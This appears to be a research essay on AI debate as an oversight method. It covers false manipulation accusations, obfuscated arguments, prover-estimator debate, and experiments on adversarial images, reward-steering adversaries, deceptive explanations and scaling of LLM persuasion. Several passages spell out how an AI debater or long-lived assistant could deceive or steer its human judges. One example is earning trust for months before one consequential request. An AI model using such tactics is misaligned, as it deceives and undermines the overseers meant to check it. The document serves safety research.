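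### When a losing debater cries manipulation

The opponent is supposed to warn the judge of an attack, but a debater could also raise a false alarm. Wei Dai gave an example in an online discussion. Suppose Alice is about to lose, and she tells the judge that Bob is attempting a "mind hack" and that reading anything more from him will complete it. The judge can ask her to explain how Bob's earlier messages were part of the attack, but she can invent a story and hide an attack of her own inside it. Normally the judge would then ask Bob for his side, but if Alice is telling the truth, reading his reply would complete the attack.

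The researcher Dai was questioning suggested that whenever Alice asks the judge to stop reading Bob, the judge should stop and pick the winner at random, giving Alice a 25% chance. Those odds are low enough to deter a debater with a decent case from asking. Dai replied that the rule would reward real attacks, because Bob would still win 75% of the time when Alice caught him attacking. Both debaters might then race to attack first.

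No other percentage solves the problem. Let *w* be the accuser's chance of winning once the judge stops reading, and let *v* be a debater's chance of winning by ordinary argument. A false accusation pays if

*w* > *v*,

and an attack pays, even if the opponent always catches it, if

1 − *w* > *v*.

To deter both accusing and attacking, *v* has to be at least one half. If debate is working, a debater defending a wrong answer will usually have a lower chance of winning than that, in which case it will always gain from one or the other.

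The best reply is to drop the coin toss. The judge keeps reading both sides, and Alice has to explain in words what is wrong with Bob's messages. If she succeeds, Bob loses, so attacking doesn't help him. If she fails, she gains nothing from the accusation. This works if exposing an attempt to confuse the judge is easier than carrying one out, which closely resembles the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

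Dai objected that this assumption rules out a class of weaknesses. One example is a buffer overflow, a programming error that can let an attacker take over a computer by sending it more data than it has set aside room for. If people had a similar flaw, Alice's explanation would not help, because the judge would still be reading Bob's messages while she gave it. Dai could not find an argument for the assumption in the original debate proposal, and the other researcher did not have one either.

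Developers could add to the rule's protection by passing a disputed debate to a fresh judge, or by showing it in small pieces to several people, as in Christiano's scheme for splitting up questions. These measures would help against attacks that build up slowly or depend on context, but not against one that works on most people within a sentence or two. Dai's objection is therefore fatal only if attacks that fast exist.

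### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can also fail without any manipulation. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. The researchers chose judges who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. They also kept changing the rules to stop the debaters' tricks. For example, dishonest debaters would make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant, so the researchers let the opponent question a teammate of the debater who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

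One problem remained after all these changes. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that neither side could find.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The honest debater says that it has factors, and offers the test along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has none. If it did, the smaller one would have to lie below the number's square root, so the dishonest debater splits that range at some point *X* and makes two claims:

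1. There is no factor below *X*.
2. There is no factor between *X* and the square root.

One of these is false. The honest debater can't reliably tell which, because doing so split after split would let it factor the number. It can only answer that one of them must be wrong. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest proof is wrong but that it can't tell which. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 ranges, and 1,023 of them contain no factor. If the judge checks one range, the dishonest debater's claim about it will almost certainly be true. The steps of the honest proof will also check out, so the judge learns very little.

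Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that the proof is far easier to check than the search for factors, so failing to find an error in the proof means much more than failing to find the factors. But they also describe how to build such arguments on other subjects. Suppose the false conclusion is that a bridge is safe. The dishonest debater picks a statement about the soil that neither side can check, and claims that the statement is true and that, if it is true, the bridge is safe. Exactly one of these claims is false, because either the soil is not as described, or it is and the bridge is unsafe anyway. The debater can then split each claim in the same way, using another statement that neither side can check. Twenty rounds produce about a million claims, only one of which is false.

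As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they were studying. The resulting arguments were hard to tell apart from honest ones, which could also be long and depend on every step. Less than half of one honest argument already took about 30 steps, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater.

The problem removes most of debate's theoretical advantage. With unlimited computing power, debaters could help a judge solve any problem in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can run only fast programs, the judge can trust them only on problems in MA. That class is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness, so debate would do little better than having one system write out a full solution for somebody to check. Experts know many things that they can't write out this way.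 A physicist may be rightly confident in an answer because of intuition built up over many problems, yet be unable to justify it to a layperson step by step.

A judge can accept or reject arguments like these. Accepting them lets dishonest debaters win without any skill at influencing people, which brings *D*, the ability at which deception succeeds too often, down to a low level. Rejecting them is safe, but it also rules out true answers supported only by long, fragile arguments, which raises the lower edge, *L*.

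### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply to this problem is a set of rules under which the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the "prover", splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the "estimator", gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's number is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen part until they reach a claim simple enough for the human judge to check and rule on. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she got the direction right, and loses them if she got it wrong. At earlier steps there is no ruling to compare Bob's numbers with, so his numbers for the parts are checked against the number he gave for the whole.

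Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime, and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. Bob says her claim is certainly false. He doesn't know which range contains the factor, so he gives each a 90% chance of being free of factors. Alice doesn't know either. If she picks a range at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero.

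*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that something like this is always possible. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can produce probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. He needs computing power comparable to hers if she splits each claim into only a few parts. For *q* parts, the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

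The difficulty comes when Alice is honest. Suppose the number is prime and a dishonest Bob gives the same answers. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but only ten percentage points off on each range. If Alice picks a range and splits it into ten again, he can spread his error so that he is only one point off on each part. Alice can collect very little for errors this small, so her true argument earns hardly more than a false one.

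The guarantee for honest debaters therefore requires stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. This ρ is the same measure of fragility that Li and colleagues use in their later protocol. It is 4 for a conclusion that two thirds of the papers support, and 10 for the argument with ten ranges. Over *d* levels, an honest Alice can count on an average reward of at least

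1/ρ^(*d*+1).

With ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/256. To show in this way that a 617-digit number is prime, she would need about 300 levels. Her guaranteed reward would then be around 1 in 10³⁰⁰, too small for any training process to detect.

Unstable arguments make the scheme less useful but not unsafe. Bob can beat them whether they are true or false, so the system learns not to rely on them. Alice also needs only one stable argument for each question, even if most of the available ones are unstable. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from its original definition of stability, but kept the basic trade-off.

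How much this helps depends on how often stable arguments exist. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was telling honest but fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and the new rules reject both. Barnes suggested that obfuscation might be rare in practice, perhaps because most of what debaters know has a short, stable argument behind it. The debaters in the physics experiments may also have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving also regard this as an open question. A judge would need reason to believe that the lines of evidence are independent, since ten studies that share one faulty dataset provide little more evidence than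 one.

Like the original debate proposal, the scheme also needs evenly matched debaters, as Irving confirmed in the discussion.

The commenter Charlie Steiner raised a different problem, that of a biased judge. Suppose people always rate cheerfully worded claims as more likely to be true. Alice chooses how to word the parts, so she can make people's ratings of them contradict each other. Bob must then either predict those ratings, which makes his numbers inconsistent, or keep his numbers consistent and disagree with the judge at the end. Steiner suspected that Alice would gain points either way. If so, a scheme designed to defeat obfuscation would still reward a debater for finding the judge's weaknesses.

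In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran the first full training test of the scheme, using questions about long reading passages. The debaters did not learn to reason truthfully, and instead settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradual training can learn, and they deny that model size alone explains it. But both debaters started from a model with only a billion parameters that sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training, so the result is weak evidence about systems strong enough to need this kind of oversight.

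### The weakest judge and the best attack

The band could be narrower than debate's average performance suggests. Its lower edge depends on whether ordinary judges decide ordinary questions better with the arguments than without them. When a single wrong verdict could do great harm, the upper edge depends on the most exploitable judge and the best attack anyone can find.

Suppose an attack works on one person in a thousand. The experiment with detective stories had 369 judges, and a group of that size would have a 69% chance of including nobody vulnerable. Even if one judge was vulnerable, the effect on the average would be too small to notice. An AI company that used a thousand judges would have a 63% chance of employing at least one vulnerable judge.

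The best attack may also work on far more people than any known attack. A charismatic preacher might win over one listener in twenty. If a system could imitate sixty such persuaders and choose the right one for each listener, it could win over 95% of people, assuming each persuader appeals to a random twentieth of the population. The real figure would be lower, because people who fall for one persuader would tend to fall for others, but it could still be many times higher than for any single human persuader.

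Altman made a similar point in his 2025 interview, quoting a warning he had once heard about people who think propaganda doesn't work on them: "They just haven't found the right thing for you yet." He thought only a few people in ten thousand were so close to losing touch with reality that a chatbot could cause it. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor, people are pretty hard to persuade. Both could be right, because Cowen was describing how most people respond to most arguments, which is a poor guide to how the most vulnerable person would respond to the argument that suits them best.

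To account for this difference, Barnes has asked for experiments that test whether debate gets the correct answer with very high reliability, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Irving agreed. A gain in average accuracy from 70% to 80% would be good evidence that the debaters had passed the lower edge, but almost no evidence about how far away the upper edge was.

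Developers can reduce the risk from weak judges. If they assign judges at random, a debater cannot choose the most vulnerable one. If three judges have to agree and their weaknesses are independent, an attack that works on one person in a thousand will fool all three in only one debate in a billion. A plan that can survive several bad verdicts, like the one Buhl's team sketched, also depends less on the worst case. But none of this helps much against a weakness that most people share.

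### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about how persuasive AI is or will become. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *Persuasion Undermining Control*, surveyed selected researchers about ways that persuasive AI could weaken human control. The researchers differed widely on which scenarios were the riskiest, because they differed on how effective AI persuasion is. For debate in particular, the two sides would give different answers to these questions:

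- Can any message disable a person's judgement before an opponent has a chance to respond? If so, there is no good reply to Dai's objection.
- As models learn more about a subject, does their power to persuade grow at the same rate, and does it grow because their reasons get better?
- How often does an important true answer have a stable argument behind it that a model could find? If the answer is "rarely", debate can be safe only by being of little use.
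- Can a debater recognize the attacks and errors of an opponent as strong as itself, and will the judge believe it when it points them out?
- Do people's worst weaknesses differ from person to person, so that a panel of judges can make up for them, or do most people share them?

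## How far people can be steered without reasons

Wei Dai's objection rules out debate only if a message can overcome a person's judgement before the opponent can reply. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which computers searched for inputs that would change what people saw or chose. These inputs included pictures with slightly altered pixels, sequences of rewards, and explanations of an answer. The effects were mostly larger when the inputs gave people more to reason about.

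### Altered pictures

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. Image-recognition networks are very vulnerable to them. In one well-known case, a change too faint to see made a network label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers generally assumed that such changes had no effect on people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They searched for alterations to pictures that would fool all of ten networks, for example into labelling a cat as a dog. No pixel's brightness changed by more than 40 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The changes were large enough to notice, but someone with time to look would still see a cat. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns, and the person pressed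 one of two buttons to say what the picture had shown.

In some trials, neither answer was right. A person might see an image of an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the alteration had no effect, people would choose "dog" half the time. They chose the answer that the image had been altered towards significantly more often than that for all three pairs (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage).

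In other trials the right answer was available and the limit was 32 levels. The alterations led people to make more mistakes. Any noise might do that, so Elsayed's team also showed pictures with the alteration flipped upside down but the picture left upright, which has almost no effect on networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to reanalyse the same 38 people's answers, found that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the alteration the right way up.

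A judge can look at a picture for longer than a sixteenth of a second. In the trials with no right answer, the bias was significant when people responded quickly but not when they responded slowly. People with unlimited time generally recognized the pictures correctly, although the alterations still caused some errors. In a test by Veerabadran's team, about 50 people who could look at the cat and dog pictures for as long as they liked got 13.5% of the altered ones wrong, against 8.9% of those with the alteration turned upside down. Some of that difference may be because the alteration covers informative parts of the animal.

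Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes without any time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture side by side, such as an omelette. The researchers altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then asked which looked more like a cat. At the smallest setting, no pixel changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. People chose the copy altered towards the category they were asked about 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A neural network that wasn't used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. Two similar experiments, with 389 and 396 people, also found a bias. Averaged over changes of 2 to 16 levels, the bias was between 3 and 7 percentage points in all three experiments.

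The bias is small but very unlikely to be a fluke, and it grew with the size of the change. The choice was also an odd one, since neither omelette looks much like a cat. When people saw a single altered picture and had to say what it was, they made few mistakes, even at 16 levels.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* reports far larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people altered photographs of animals, each for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose among nine categories. About 60% of answers named the category the researchers had aimed for, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. When the researchers aimed only to stop people seeing the original animal, about 90% of answers did not name it.

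Gaziv and colleagues measured an alteration by its total size over the whole picture. On their scale, two photographs typically differ by about 130, the greatest possible difference is 388, and their strongest results came at 30. Random noise of size 30 does not stop people recognizing a picture. Spread evenly, a change of that size would move each colour value by about 20 levels out of 255, ten times the smallest change in the omelette experiment but within the limit Elsayed's team used. The proportion of people who chose the target rose above 10% at a size of 9. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, a cruder method, required a size of 47 to do the same, about five times what the search needed.

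It is debatable whether these pictures fooled anyone. Elsayed and colleagues considered whether their own alterations had misled people or had changed what the pictures showed. They could argue that people were misled, because those with enough time still saw the original animal. The same argument does not work for the 60% result, because lengthening the view from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people lost the original category. Haste therefore does not explain the effect, at least below one second. The alterations also add recognizable features of the target. If a photograph of a frog has acquired the features of a dog, "dog" is a reasonable description, and the viewer in a sense has a reason to say so.

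The size of the change and the kind of network used to design it seem to matter more than a few hundred extra milliseconds of viewing time. None of these experiments tested the strongest alterations on people who could study the picture for a minute and discuss it with someone else, which would be closer to a judge's position.

### Why the attacks carry over to people

To attack a network, a program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer, then makes the changes that push the answer toward the one the attacker wants. This requires access to the network's internal workings. Nobody has such access to a brain, so the attacker uses networks as substitutes for the person. Alterations that fool several networks often fool another one with a different design, and Elsayed and colleagues extended this method to people. They also gave their networks an artificial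 retina, which blurs the outer parts of a picture as the human eye does, so that the search would ignore details people cannot see.

The networks' resemblance to the brain's wiring is unlikely to be the main reason their alterations bias people. Veerabadran's team compared convolutional networks, which apply small filters across a picture and were inspired by the visual system, with self-attention networks, which compare all parts of a picture with each other and were first developed for language processing. Alterations from both designs biased people, who chose the target 51.5% of the time with convolutional networks and 52.5% with self-attention networks, a difference that was not significant. In a direct comparison, people preferred the pictures from the self-attention network.

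Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks have both become sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. For example, fur tends to appear inside certain outlines, so a faint trace of one is weak evidence of an animal. This evidence may decide a network's answer, while a person mostly disregards it but leans slightly the same way. Consistent with this, people preferred alterations with stronger edges.

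Gaziv's team used networks whose developers had hardened them by training them on adversarial examples until small changes no longer fooled them. Alterations of the same size made with ordinary networks had almost no effect on people. Hardening seems to stop a network from relying on patterns that mean nothing to people, so the search has to use patterns that people also respond to. A moderate level of hardening produced the most efficient attacks.

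Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could reliably predict how a machine would label such images, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that the agreement was weak and variable, and that it fell nearly to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. Much of the remaining agreement looked like educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. This criticism is less damaging to the omelette experiment, in which people gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks.

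A newer experiment used hardened networks and gave people unlimited time. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) created 1,008 pictures that made two such networks disagree, each with high confidence, and showed the pictures to 60 people. The majority view of other people predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each of the four networks predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance.

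In that comparison, exactly one of the two networks had to agree with each answer, so the four networks' average had to be about 50%. The figures show only that none of the four was closer to people than the others. A fairer test uses 17 other hardened networks that had no role in creating the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

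Even good networks are only partial models of human vision, so a search that relies on them will often find pictures that fool the model but not people. This limits today's attacks. A more accurate model would partly remove the limit, which is why Gaziv and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

### Learned adversaries in games of choice

An attacker can also build a model of how people choose. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this in two stages. Their main example is a game in which the player picks the left or right square each round and sees a smiling face if the choice earns a reward, or a sad face if not.

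In the first stage, the researchers trained a small neural network on records of 484 people playing an ordinary version of the game. The network predicted each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards, so it could stand in for a human player.

In the second stage, they trained another program, the adversary, against the simulated player. Before each round, the adversary decided whether each square would give a reward. It earned a point whenever the simulated player chose one particular square, the target. It could practise for hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with people.

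The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not steer people by giving the target more rewards. It then played against 157 new people, using the network from the first stage to track each person's choices and react to them. They chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had favored neither square. The simulated player had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so most of the effect carried over to real people.

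The adversary steered players by controlling which rewards they found. Suppose the left square is the target, and a player who has had several rewards from it is 90% likely to choose it again. A reward placed on the right square counts towards the required 25, but the player has only a 10% chance of finding it. The adversary used up many of the right square's rewards this way. Once a player had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded that choice only occasionally, saving rewards for later. If the player started choosing the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back.

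The adversary needed an accurate model of the player to do this. Its success rate against the simulated human player was 76.4%, compared with 58.1% for an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm instead.

This is mostly deception by the definitions used here. Players chose the left square because it had given them smiling faces when they tried it, which is a good reason, but they didn't know that somebody was choosing their evidence. The smiling faces were all genuine, just as every statement in a misleading argument can be true.

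A second task came closer to influence without reasons. People saw a series of 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind, which made up 90% of them, and do nothing for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, which gave people no reason to press the key at the wrong moment. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their model to 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 others, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press out of habit, but not so many that they became alert again. It caused only about two extra errors in 350 responses, but it had no information about how each person was responding.

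In the third task, which was about trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a program that repaid random amounts. An adversary trained instead to equalize the two sides' earnings left a smaller gap between them than random repayments did.

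Some people may be predictably easier to steer than others. In preliminary work that builds on these tasks, George, Iyer and colleagues (*Attractor Inversion*) found that a person's ordinary pattern of choices was correlated with how much an adversary disrupted it (*r* = −0.60, or about 36% of the variation). An attacker could use a measure like this to find the most vulnerable judge, but developers could use it first to screen judges or to notice when a judge's pattern of choices begins to drift.

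### Misleading explanations

Explanations influence people through their reasoning, so an explanation that persuades someone of a wrong answer does so largely by deception, even if tone and authority help. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system called the headline true or false, and the person could revise their rating. Some people also received an explanation written by the language model GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

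In the 2024 preprint of this research, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, a wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by another 0.72. In both cases, about 70% of the total shift came from the label alone, which gave people little to go on except that an AI system had said so.

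False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that their novelty or emotional content may be the cause, as with fake news. But the rating scale may account for part of the difference. Somebody who gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. The result is therefore weak evidence that false explanations are inherently more convincing.

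Explanations for false headlines were less effective when they did not logically support their conclusions. But doing well on a test of reflective thinking gave no significant protection, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to fall for a wrong explanation of it. This matters for choosing judges, because a judge can follow the logic and still lack the facts needed to see that a premise is false.

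In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) compared several styles of explanation in an experiment with 205 people. People reported almost as much trust in wrong answers with misleading explanations as in right answers with honest ones. The most effective explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning normal for the subject. People were more vulnerable on harder tasks. They were also more vulnerable in factual subjects such as medicine and business than in mathematics and law, where they could probably check more of the reasoning themselves.

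More persuasive wording does not always influence people more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether somebody earned more than a certain income or whether a pupil had passed a course. Everyone saw an AI model's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some people also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The style made no significant difference to how often people were right. People followed the AI model more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the extremely persuasive style seemed to weaken this effect.

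These explanations were honest attempts to support the model's prediction, but in an exploratory analysis they increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. A plausible explanation may make people less discriminating even when nobody is trying to mislead them. This danger is more ordinary than a mind hack and much better supported by evidence.

### From a biased choice to a judge's verdict

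Unlike most of the people in these experiments, the judge of a debate reads text, which has far less room to hide anything than a picture does. A picture in the Gaziv experiment consists of 150,528 colour values, and a program can adjust each one by an amount that nobody would notice. In a 20-word message, a debater chooses only 20 words, and the judge can see them all. Changing a word usually changes what the message says, and an opponent can quote it and object. Text can still influence people through tone, repetition or order.

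Developers could keep this advantage by limiting debaters to plain text, without pictures, voices or control over the layout. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that altered pictures might make a person's face seem more trustworthy. They did not test this, but if it works, a debater that speaks through a video of a face could use it to gain a judge's trust.

An adversary needs a model of the person it steers, and training for debate could supply one. In the plan by Buhl's team, people judge some debates, a model learns to imitate them, and the debaters then train against that model. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained their adversary against a model that had learned to imitate people. But their adversary alone decided which evidence a player saw, whereas in a debate the opponent can show the judge what the other debater leaves out.

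Someone opposing the adversary could have foiled it in the game with the two squares by telling the player, "the right square keeps paying when you don't choose it". Much of the adversary's power depended on the player hearing from nobody else. A warning would help less in the task with 350 shapes, because people still get tired and lose attention even when they know they will. Perceptual effects may also survive a warning. The two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them, but that person can stop relying on how they look. Similarly, a judge with time and a reason to check can discount a feeling that one side is right.

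The main difference between biasing a choice and controlling a considered verdict is that someone reaching a considered verdict has arguments to go on. In the omelette experiment, people had nothing else to decide by, so even a tiny influence could show. Suppose the influence works like weak evidence that moves an undecided person from 50% to 52%. If the arguments have already made a judge 90% likely to choose the right answer, the same influence in favour of the wrong one lowers this only to about 89%.

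A weak bias could still matter when a question is so difficult that the judges are all undecided. If each is 52% likely to lean towards the wrong answer, a panel of 101 would choose it about 66% of the time. Training could also find and reinforce a bias that makes little difference to any one verdict. It takes about 2,400 debates to distinguish a 52% chance of winning from 50% with reasonable confidence, and a training run may contain far more debates than that.

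None of these experiments found a way to make most people, with time to think, reach a conclusion that the evidence in front of them clearly contradicted. The 60% result is the strongest for perception, but it depended on visibly changing the picture. The clearest cases of influence without reasons were a 52% to 48% split in choosing between two omelettes and about two extra errors in 350 responses. Selected rewards and wrong explanations had much larger effects, and both worked by giving people misleading grounds for a choice. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results make it likely that *D*, the ability at which deception succeeds too often, is lower than *N*, the ability at which non-rational influence does. If so, deception is the tighter limit on the upper edge.

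A long-lived assistant has more opportunities to steer a person than a debater has to steer a judge it meets once. It works with the same person every day and can see which suggestions they accept. If a researcher consults it 50 times a day, it can observe as many choices in two days as the adversary did in a typical simulated game with the two squares. It can also choose what to mention and when, often with no opponent present. It can be helpful for months before making the one request that matters, as the adversary in the trust game was for a few rounds. In the plan by Buhl's team, the "oracle" that discusses ideas with the developers would have most of these opportunities.

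Fan and colleagues found some reassuring evidence about repeated contact with an AI system. People's trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation given with it and little on earlier tasks, and it gradually fell when they repeatedly caught the system misleading them. But this was one experiment with strangers, and it didn't test months of work with a familiar assistant that had usually been right. Developers could reduce the risk by rotating the people who work with a system and limiting what it remembers about each of them. The assistant would then know less about the work, though, and that knowledge is much of what makes a long-lived assistant useful.

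## Does AI persuasion grow with capability, and does it work by giving reasons?

A debater that argues in plain text is more like a chatbot than an altered picture, and researchers have measured how far chatbots can change the opinions of tens of thousands of people. Most of these experiments concern politics, and the chatbot has no opponent. They still bear on the capability band because they show whether more capable models persuade better and whether they do it by giving better reasons. A model whose reasons improve becomes more useful to a judge as it becomes more persuasive, but one that persuades in some other way only gets closer to the band's upper edge.

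*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 UK adults exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions on subjects such as housing, tax and immigration. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of people who had no such conversation.

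### Model size and training

Larger models were more persuasive. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of openly available models the same training in conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's initial training added 1.83 points to its persuasive effect (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25).

Commercial models showed no such clear trend. A tenfold increase in computation added 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although those models had taken an estimated 5.5 and 12 times as much computation. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was about the same size, by 3.5 points. Across all the models, a tenfold increase added 1.59 points. At that rate, gaining 3.5 points from scale alone would take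 about 160 times as much computation.

Hackenburg and his co-authors therefore expect post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text, to matter more for persuasion than model size in the near future. Persuasion may still depend on capability, because post-training also makes models better at reasoning and explaining. Outsiders could not see what OpenAI had changed in the newer GPT-4o. It may have persuaded better because it was more capable, because its training had favoured whatever people found convincing, or both.

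The researchers' own attempts to train models for persuasion are easier to interpret. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment made no significant difference. The researchers also used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect, a method called best-of-n sampling. For open models that started with an effect of 7.3 points, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the method added 2.3 points, about as much as a nearly twentyfold increase in computation would have. It made a small model that could run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

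Selecting among candidate replies made the small model more persuasive without teaching it anything new about politics, so optimization pressure can raise persuasive power while capability stays the same. Selection added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models' effect of 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) appear to have found the reverse, that imitation helps and optimization adds little or nothing. They had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. A small model wrote most of the texts, tailoring them to each reader. The team had first trained this model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused requests to write persuasively. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments then increased its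 effect by 0.30 standard deviations, a fairly small gain. A final stage, which trained it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03.

The two sets of results may be compatible. A model that writes like a conspiracy website has more to learn from good arguments than an ordinary chatbot does. The final stage also reused the arguments from the stage before it, whereas Hackenburg's team had new records of how tens of thousands of conversations had gone. GPT-4's texts in Dalmiere's experiment had no more effect than a neutral text, so the format may have made persuasion difficult for any persuader. Dalmiere and co-authors did not register their analysis in advance, and they caution that failing to find a benefit from the final stage doesn't prove there was none.

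Tailoring arguments to the listener made little difference. Hackenburg's team gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes nine facts about their background and politics. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results make it less likely that a system could greatly increase its influence by tailoring its arguments to each listener, at least when it has only a short profile. An assistant that had worked with somebody for months would know far more about them.

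### More facts, less accurate facts

Each model also received one of eight instructions about how to persuade. The most effective, to provide plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can." Two methods with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic conversation about personal experience.

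Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

These results suggest that chatbots persuade people by giving them reasons. But a reason is useful only if it is true. The researchers had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Accuracy tended to fall under the conditions that made models more persuasive:

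| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the reply with the highest predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a large open model to make up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

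The instruction to use facts also reduced the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of two experiments.

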